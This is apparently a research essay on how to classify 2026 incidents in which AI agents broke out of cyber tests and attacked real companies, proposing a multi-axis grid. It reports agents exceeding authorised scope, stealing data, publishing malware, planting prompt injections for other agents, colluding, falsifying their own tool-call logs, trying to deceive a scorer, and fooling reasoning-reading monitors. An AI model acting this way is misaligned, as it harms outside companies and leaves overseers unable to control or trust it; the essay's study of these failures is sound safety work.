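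Public incident records don't help much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

The July incident is unusually well documented. AISI published a technical report with samples of the agent's reasoning, and researchers at AISI and Anthropic studied the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's follow-up, also reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went beyond the intended scope.

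Neither organisation is a neutral judge of who was at fault. AISI has reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, and Anthropic the open network and missing filters. Even so, AISI listed its own mistakes, and Anthropic published evidence that its model behaved worse than others. Järviniemi and colleagues say that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a forthcoming independent review. METR, which did not choose the operator's precautions, could assess them and check whether any instruction in the record explains the attack.

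## The assumption that the goal is fixed

Labels for attacks, from tactics in MITRE ATT&CK to broad terms such as espionage and extortion, often depend on the attacker's goal. These labels are easiest to apply when that goal stays the same throughout the attack. But an agent may adopt many new goals during a run, and in 2026 such goals led agents from four developers to enter the systems of real companies.

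### Assigned goals, subgoals and goals of an agent's own

An assigned goal is what the operator asks the agent to achieve, such as retrieving the flag in a capture-the-flag task. A subgoal is something the agent pursues because it seems likely to help with the assigned goal, such as finding a password. A goal of the agent's own is one it would pursue even if doing so didn't help with the assigned goal. An agent that copied itself to an outside server so it could keep running after the test would have such a goal.

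Subgoals can form long chains. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to get a flag from a fictional company and decided to do it by publishing a malicious software package. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. According to Anthropic, the model then looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. An investigator who saw only that step would probably have recorded an attempted financial crime, but the money was the fifth subgoal in a chain that began with the flag.

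The argument against assuming a fixed goal runs as follows:

1. Analysts sort actions by the actor's aim.
2. Agents form new aims during a run.
3. So an action's category can change during the run, or nobody can tell which category it belongs to.

Human attackers form new aims too, and ATT&CK can represent this because its tactics are subgoals. An attacker who steals a password and then starts collecting files has moved from one tactic to another. The argument is therefore weak against labels for single steps. It matters more for labels that cover a whole incident, because analysts have to infer the final aim from the steps. How much it matters depends on whether agents ever form aims that are more than steps towards the assigned goal.

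### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and on the same day two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

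Accounts of the incident have differed on which test was involved. OpenAI named ExploitGym, as did Wijk and colleagues. Anthropic corrected the test's name on 3 August in its post about its own incidents. The agents also took files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks, which may have added to the confusion.

In an ExploitGym task, the agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a known flaw in a program. The agent was told that it must use the specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the experts who built the test suspected some tasks were impossible, and that the models came to the same conclusion. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed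 with one another during the incident.

The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30% to 40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If they are right, models must have passed at least 70 tasks in an unintended way. That is possible, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check how models passed, but the creators' estimate may also be too high.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of these agents to an internal research model, which OpenAI trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

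The order in which the agents' aims changed is fairly clear from the transcripts. They first tried to exploit the specified flaws. Those that got stuck looked for outside information and asked one another for help. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had a general way to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have been enough to pass, but the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, they used exposed credentials, ran their own code on the company's servers, and copied private data and code.

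The attack therefore served a subgoal that existed only because of a mistaken belief about the marking. Nobody could have worked out the attack's purpose from the assigned task alone.

OpenAI's descriptions show that even the assigned goal is open to interpretation. In July it wrote that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true, depending on whether the goal was to get a passing score, which the agents never stopped pursuing, or to exploit a particular flaw, which many of them had given up on before they reached Hugging Face.

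### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's report describes the attack as a search for solutions. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. They had AI models label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

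| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Another agent's instruction, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had an average of 3.7 reasons each. When the labelling model had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. A scheme that allows one aim per attack would discard most of this information. The category would also depend on a close judgment between stealing data, if the agent was looking for answers, and preparing a kind of fraud, if it was learning to deceive a scorer.

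These labels are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail. They relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The transcripts are not fully reliable either, because the investigators found that agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls in about 7% of them, apparently as small tests. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

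Some agents also acted against their assigned goal. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help other agents cheat. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, but others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent expected that helping the others would make it fail its own task, so helping them was no longer a subgoal of that task. This is the best evidence of a goal that no operator had assigned in all the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

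This evidence falls well short of showing that the agents had a private agenda. Many of those that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. They were still working to pass ExploitGym, but on behalf of the group. OpenAI accepts that messages between agents caused some of them to "deviate from their goal". That goal seems to have widened from passing one task to helping everyone pass, and whether the wider goal counts as the agents' own depends partly on definition.

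Training can blur the distinction further. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If a subgoal earns rewards often enough, an agent may come to pursue it out of habit, even in tasks where it doesn't help.

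The limits of the task were much clearer than the agents' motives. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

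### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, while preparing records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. Irregular had built all four exercises, in which the model had to retrieve a flag. The prompts described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

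| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the fictional company through a published package | Published malware that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued until its session ended |
| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down automatically | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems | Decided the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
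| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data; in one run it also deleted an account | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information | Hardly ever considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise |

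The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and in each one the model was still looking for the flag when the run ended or the model stopped.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to operational problems and noted that the exercise, by design, instructed the models to attack something. Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that the target was a real company.

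By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* was also blaming two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and the other was recklessness about harm. The September assessment still found no goal beyond the assigned one. Anthropic had changed its mind about how the models pursued that goal and how they came to believe their actions were harmless.

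The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from comparing the model's judgments with those of separate copies. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 the results of each tool call from its incident, one at a time, and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real, whereas the original model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. This gap overstates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model didn't address the question at all in 27% of cases. The gap was smaller but still large in a fairer comparison using the research model, which spent a long stretch of its run debating whether the internet was real. It judged 31% of the evidence from that period real, while separate copies judged 66% real.

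Mythos 5's stated belief also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, after roughly 1,400 actions. Late in the run, the share rose to around 30% after the scaffold shortened the record of the model's earlier work. An analyst who classified the run by belief would have to call the planning knowing misuse and the execution an honest mistake, although the goal and the plan stayed the same.

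### Rerunning the decisive moments

Anthropic's reruns of the incidents quantify the difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's systems in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that interaction was read-only. When a message from the operator prohibited access, the model stopped completely. Its behavior depended on permission, although in the original run it had hardly considered whether it had any.

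When Mythos 5 was given stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to the package, the share of reruns in which it mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same rate as before. When it was told unambiguously that the system was live, it no longer published the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

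Reminding Mythos 5 of the task's scope worked well only when the reminder was recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. An operator who states the scope only once, at the start of a 30-hour run, may therefore get much less protection than these tests suggest.

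The reruns left Anthropic much less reassured by the research model's behaviour. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

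When Anthropic added an instruction that the same model could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but an error in the scaffold kept it running. An agent with its own reasons for breaking into companies would be unlikely to try to quit. Some of the persistence in these incidents came from exercises that gave the agent no way to stop.

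All these results are limited because the edited records still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and because other AI models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages.

### How often newer models do the same

To test models from the start of a task, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

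These rates probably exaggerate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. The models that did harm also correctly said that some or all of the situation was fake. They might leave a real target alone, but Mythos 5's record outside the simulation is a reason not to rely on that.

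A second set of tests used programming jobs that a model couldn't complete without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic reports a higher rate, 70%, for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that variant in settings that rewarded cheating. This result fits OpenAI's account of what caused its own agents' behaviour.

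Training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic has tasks in which the model earns a reward only for accepting that it can't succeed. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it thought they might make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of the model trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

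### What Google, Meta and METR have disclosed

Google's Gemini model broke into protected systems in three cases, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in public. Willison (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of 18 September, in which Google said that the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google had known about the cases since July but had not thought them worth disclosing, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped at once.

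Stopping is clearly better than what Opus 4.7 did. But by Google's reasoning, an intrusion is minor if the agent meant well and withdrew. By then the agent had entered a stranger's system, which can be a control incident even if it does no damage. Google's account is also much less detailed than Anthropic's, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the model would stop as reliably in reruns.

In early August Meta became the third large developer to report such an incident, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service during one of Irregular's tests. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* includes a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered a company's internal systems. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another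 company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular attributed the incident to the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it involved no "sandbox escape". OpenAI has since reported that a misconfigured Irregular test gave its models internet access too.

Faults in one firm's tests gave models from three developers access to the internet. This supports the part of Anthropic's July interpretation that blamed operations. The faults don't explain why some models stopped and others continued. Meta's public statement omits the prompt and the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't compare its model with the others.

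METR's only published findings on these incidents concern Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

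### Whether scope is a better basis than goal

The main objection to the argument about shifting goals is Anthropic's finding that its models had no goal beyond the assigned task. The models pursued the flag from the first action to the last, while their methods and their assessment of their surroundings changed. On this view, the agents formed subgoals, as any human attacker does, and a classification scheme can still assume a fixed goal.

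This is probably right for Anthropic's four incidents. All four can be explained without a hidden goal, and the models' readiness to quit is evidence against one. The finding can't be conclusive, because a goal that never conflicted with the task might leave no trace in a transcript. The objection is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, where some agents gave up their own tasks for the group.

Even if the goal never changes, it is a poor basis for sorting these cases. Mythos 5 had the same goal when it attacked practice machines with permission and when it entered a security company's database. Labelling them by final goal would put both under authorised testing, while labelling them by immediate aim would put both under attempts to gain access. Neither label would show that the database belonged to a company with no part in the exercise.

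Scope does record this, and an analyst can usually establish it without knowing what the agent believed. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it was given only the messages, tool calls and results. In that run, the agent's reasoning made a harmful action harder to recognise.

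But a rule that relied only on stated scope would miss all four of Anthropic's incidents, because the prompts stated no scope. "No internet access" was a false description of the environment. A model might conclude that anything it could reach must be simulated, or that reaching the internet meant something had gone wrong and it should stop. OpenAI's case is simpler because its agents had an explicit restriction on method.

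Implied limits can fill much of the gap. A competent tester who found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target would have asked before attacking it. A firmer rule is that only a system's owner can authorise an attack on it, so neither Anthropic nor Irregular had the right to authorise one on a company that had not agreed. Opus 4.7 could apply that rule when somebody raised it. It said yes in 75% of answers when asked whether it had authorisation, but conceded every time that its actions were not permitted when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system.

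Scope is better for classifying an action than for preventing it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew they were exceeding their scope. It also doesn't explain why an agent exceeded it, which the operator needs to know to prevent a repeat. If the cause was an impossible task, the operator can check that tasks have solutions and give the agent a way to quit. If agents were helping one another, the operator can cut the connection between them. An agent with its own goal would be a much harder problem, because it might break the rules even on a task it could easily finish.

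## Classifying the same incidents on several axes at once

Some schemes give each case several labels, because the fact that an agent went outside its scope doesn't establish who directed it, whether the target was real or what happened to the target. Each label answers one of these questions separately. When a case has no human attacker, the label for who directed the agent is hard to assign, but the other labels are still usable.

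### Two existing schemes and an undirected attack

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers collected from published frameworks, has two taxonomies, one of which sorts risks by domain. Slides from a May 2026 workshop at NIST show cyberattacks in the domain of malicious actors and misuse, and misalignment (roughly, an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) in the domain of system safety and failures. An agent that attacks a stranger's software project on its own initiative fits both domains.

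The repository's other taxonomy has three causal axes, each with an "other" option for unclear cases:

- **Entity**: whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action.
- **Intent**: whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing**: whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

The 2025 spying campaign is easy to code as human, intentional and after deployment. Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a stranger's project during AISI's test is harder to classify. The entity is the AI, but the intent depends on whose goal the coder considers. The agent expected its code to run on another machine, while AISI neither wanted nor expected the attempt. The timing is also hard to classify. Kumari reports that a limited group of approved organisations had access to Mythos 5 by July, but AISI tested it in a configuration that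 nobody could buy. An analyst who searches the "AI" entries will still find this case however someone coded its intent, which a single label for misuse would not allow.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions: intent, competency (whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity, polarity (one agent or several interacting), linearity (whether the causal path is simple), reach (whether outsiders suffer) and order (direct or knock-on effects). Chin codes cyber offence as intentional and its entity as "variable", a label for dimensions that aren't central to the risk, so the attacker may be a person, an AI or both.

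That allows for an AI attacker but not for an unintended attack. The coding matters in practice because Chin attaches countermeasures to each value. Those for intentional risks include checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use, neither of which would have stopped Mythos 5. Analysing the causes of failures would have helped, but Chin lists it under unintentional risks.

The problem comes from coding a whole category of risk at once. Chin was describing possible catastrophes that could kill millions of people, and didn't design the scheme for incident records. The dimensions work fairly well when applied directly to the July attack, which was unintentional on the operator's side, was competently executed, was caused by an AI, and reached outsiders.

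### A grid for one action at a time

The grid below is a working tool, not a published standard. An analyst fills it in for one action at a time, because a single run can contain actions with different causes.

- **Direction**: the operator, an outsider, nobody, or unknown.
- **Scope**: inside what the operator authorised, outside it, or unclear.
- **Limit**: stated, implied, or not applicable.
- **Stage**: one of the 15 ATT&CK tactics, or none.
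- **Autonomy**: a person chose each step, a person approved key steps, or the agent chose every step.
- **Target**: simulated, real with the owner's consent, or real without it.
- **Effect**: the attempt failed, access only, data taken or changed, or wider harm.

The owner's consent is there because a hired security tester and a thief could otherwise have identical entries. What the agent believed is missing, since Anthropic's and AISI's investigations show how hard that is to establish. Five of the cases described earlier come out like this:

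| | Spying campaign: removing data | MegaCorp: gaining administrator access | AISI test: submitting malicious code | Hugging Face: copying private data | Opus 4.7: copying a real company's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Operator | Nobody; the order came from another agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Scope | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Limit | Not applicable | Stated, by an access refusal | Implied | Stated, as a rule on method | Implied |
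| Stage | Exfiltration | Privilege Escalation | Initial Access | Collection | Collection |
| Autonomy | People approved key steps | Agent chose every step | Agent chose every step | Agents chose every step | Agent chose every step |
| Target | Real, no consent | Simulated | Real, no consent | Real, no consent | Real, no consent |
| Effect | Data taken | Access only | Attempt failed | Data taken | Data taken |

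It looks odd to put the spies' theft "inside" scope, but scope means what the agent's own operator authorised, and these operators authorised theft.

Counting only misuse includes the spying campaign but leaves out the other four cases. Counting only control incidents includes those four and leaves out the campaign, but it groups a break-in at a fictional company with the theft of real data from Hugging Face. Classifying by attack stage merges the last two columns, even though OpenAI's agents broke a stated rule at Hugging Face and Opus 4.7 had no such rule. Anthropic could therefore begin its repairs by writing one, while OpenAI had to find out why its agents ignored theirs. A register that lists only completed harm would omit the AISI case, in which an agent spent hours deceiving strangers.

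The grid also covers conduct that isn't hacking. According to KSAT's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. "Stage" is "none", and "direction" is "nobody", since no person asked for a false tip. "Scope" is arguable, because Anthropic had asked for tasks on web pages and filling in a form is one. Another Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. That breach is easier to code, though the two acts look much the same from outside.

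### When one agent injects instructions into another

During its attack, the Mythos 5 agent planted instructions in places where, according to AISI, it reasoned that other automated AI systems might find and execute them. If a stranger's coding agent had obeyed, it would have run the malicious code.

The stranger's company would see an ordinary prompt injection. Under the US agencies' definition, as explained in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action an agent takes because of an injected prompt counts as instructed, so the company has not had a control incident. AISI has had one, because nobody told Mythos 5 to plant anything. Someone who must pick one label for the whole event can call it an attack, which leaves the attacker unspecified, or a control incident, although the agent that did the damage was following instructions.

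Two linked entries solve most of this. The entry for Mythos 5 lists "direction" as "nobody". The entry for the coding agent lists it as "an outsider", with a note that the outsider was an agent that nobody had directed. The company can then treat the case as an injection, by finding and removing the hidden text, and AISI can treat it as a failure of its test. The link also prevents double counting, since a count of losses of control should include only the one at the origin. A count of compromised agents should include the coding agent as well.

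### Why the reported rates aren't comparable

Numbers from different investigations look easy to set side by side:

| Investigation | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic, July review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
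| Anthropic, wider search by September | 7 of about 481 million | 0.0000015% |

AISI's overall figure depends on the mix of models it tested. If each model had caused incidents at the same rate as in the test, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 26 incidents, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have produced three or four.

The comparison between those two models is the most meaningful in the table because they faced the same two ranges. If the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). But the runs weren't fully independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single bad run may therefore have raised Mythos 5's total.

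AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's 0.004%, but that ratio is almost meaningless as a measure of how much more often agents misbehaved at AISI.

The incident rate depends on which runs are in the denominator. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which isn't the same as runs in which it had access and a reason to use it. BTW Media makes this point, describing the 141,006 runs as the scope of a review and noting that they varied in model, benchmark, configuration and date. Anthropic's later search added one incident and hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 even though Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. The numerator also depends on whether runs or incidents are counted, since the six runs in July made up three incidents.

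The test conditions also differed. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and some of its prompts contained errors. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access. Both organisations had removed the usual cyber safeguards, so neither rate applies to products on sale. Eurasia Review gives the same caution about the AISI figure.

AISI counted actions beyond the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to outside systems. The run in which GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with internet services therefore counts under AISI's rule but probably not under Anthropic's.

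Detection was uneven. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading, but for only 122 runs. Anthropic relied on an AI-driven search in July and later found that it had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. The wider search scanned for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Any incident that the scan failed to flag, or that Claude misread, is still counted in the denominator as a clean run.

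Totals across the industry have the same problems. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but puts the likely number at over 80 after adding other documented cases. The total depends heavily on how minor an event can be and still count. Anthropic's September search found nothing else as severe as its four incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that in October the company disclosed four further types of unintended behaviour that it considered less severe, including exploiting basic software flaws to run commands. Its agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which could be counted as one incident or 20.

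The totals also depend on when incidents are counted and on outside scrutiny. Parnes notes that the false police tip went undetected for 72 days. According to KSAT, the evaluator Transluce reported in late September that there had been failed attempts in May and June to hack a Canadian government site, but it would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. A count made in August would have omitted both the tip and these attempts.

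*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including who reports, which types of incident they report, how far a risk must have materialised, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters are anonymous. Two developers whose agents behave identically could publish very different numbers of incidents if their reporting systems differed on any one of these features.

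Replays, such as Anthropic's replay of the July attack, compare models more fairly because each model starts from the same point. Their percentages can't be used as rates for ordinary use, because they measure what a model does after hours of work that Mythos 5 had already steered towards an attack.

### NIST's planned split

NIST intends to split its guidance on AI incidents into two parts. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the May workshop, lists one workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, which focuses on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. MeriTalk reports that the resulting road map would revise SP 800-61, NIST's core guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map sets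 no deadlines. Guidance on highly capable agents that exceed their scope in training or testing would go in a separate document.

The existing 800-61 guide is for incident response teams in all kinds of organisations and covers only cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can have different roles in different events. It may be the target, or it may be a tool for deception, used by an attacker to improve phishing or by a defender in a decoy system.

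The boundary between the two parts will be hard to draw. In a talk about the AI Incident Database at the same workshop, McGregor separated unintentional harm, attacks on AI systems and misuse, then argued that misuse also becomes a security incident if the AI system was supposed to refuse the request. By that rule, the spies who talked Claude past its safeguards caused both a misuse incident and a security incident. If they had used an open model with no safeguards, the same espionage would have been classified only as misuse, even though it would have harmed the targeted organisations just as much.

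A bigger drawback is that Part B would combine misuse and malfunction. The spying campaign and Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's project would then share a heading, although the developer can ban the spies but has nobody to ban in the other case. The Hugging Face attack could fall under both parts, as a break-in and as an unintended action. These problems are minor if the guidance lets responders use both parts for one event and the first question in Part B is who directed the agent. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for documenting them.

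### Whether coders would agree

Consistent terms help only if people apply them in the same way, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. The most useful figures come from Truong-Le and colleagues' review of attacks on agents, in which two coders, choosing from eight classes, agreed on 79% of the attacks they could compare. If both had picked classes at random, in the proportions of the final labels, they would have agreed about 16% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives (0.79 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

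This leaves out the coders' disagreement about what counted as an attack. With that included, they agreed on both the record and its class for only about 126 of 367 records, or 34%. For incidents, then, agreeing on what to count may be a bigger problem than agreeing on labels. Those attacks also came from published research and all had an attacker. Coders would probably agree less about "direction" when there may be no attacker.

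Mappings to ATT&CK also vary. MITRE and Anthropic mapped the spying campaign differently, but they probably worked from different records, so comparing their mappings isn't a clean test of whether coders agree.

Automated systems can label the same transcript differently. Anthropic ran several of its systems over its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers for one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Some disagreement is expected because these systems look for different things. The monitors' error is more worrying, since network logs could show whether the target was real. The National Law Review notes that the US agencies' October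 practices advise investigators to verify key facts with humans and cross-check them with models from outside the family under investigation.

A single label can also stay in use after its source has revised it. Writing after mid-October, Parnes still reported that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, the label Anthropic had used in July but revised by September. Anthropic's September assessment gave each model separate ratings for how it treated evidence that its surroundings were real and how much concern it showed for real-world effects. Mythos 5 rated poorly on both, while the internal research model showed some concern about the effects. Anthropic describes these ratings as subjective, but they record a difference between the models that the July label hid.

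### The cost of seven labels

Each added axis gives coders another chance to disagree. If two coders agreed 79% of the time on each of seven axes, independently, they would produce identical records in only 19% of cases (0.79⁷). The options listed above also allow more than 20,000 combinations. With a few dozen known incidents, nearly all of those would be empty, and the rest would contain too few incidents for much statistical analysis.

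The 19% figure is too pessimistic because the axes are related. When nobody directed an action, the agent almost always chose every step, so a coder who gets "direction" right will usually get "autonomy" right too. Some entries can also be checked against records. Anyone with the prompt can see whether it stated a limit, although the MegaCorp case shows that coders need a rule about whether an access refusal counts as stating one.

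Coders do not have to agree on every axis for their classification of an incident to be useful. A developer deciding whether to close an account needs only "direction", and a company deciding whom to notify needs only "target" and "effect", so a disagreement about the stage of the attack would not change either decision. With a single label, two coders might disagree about "misuse" because one was thinking of the operator's intent and the other of the damage, and a reader could not tell that this was why they disagreed.

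The objection about usefulness is stronger. Somebody responding to a live intrusion won't fill in seven fields. Direction, scope and effect would be enough for a first report, and investigators could add the other fields once they have the full trajectory.

"Unknown" and "unclear" entries can make agreement figures misleading, because two coders who choose the same one count as agreeing even though neither has worked out where the incident belongs on that axis. Reports that publish agreement figures for a grid like this should also give the share of such entries.
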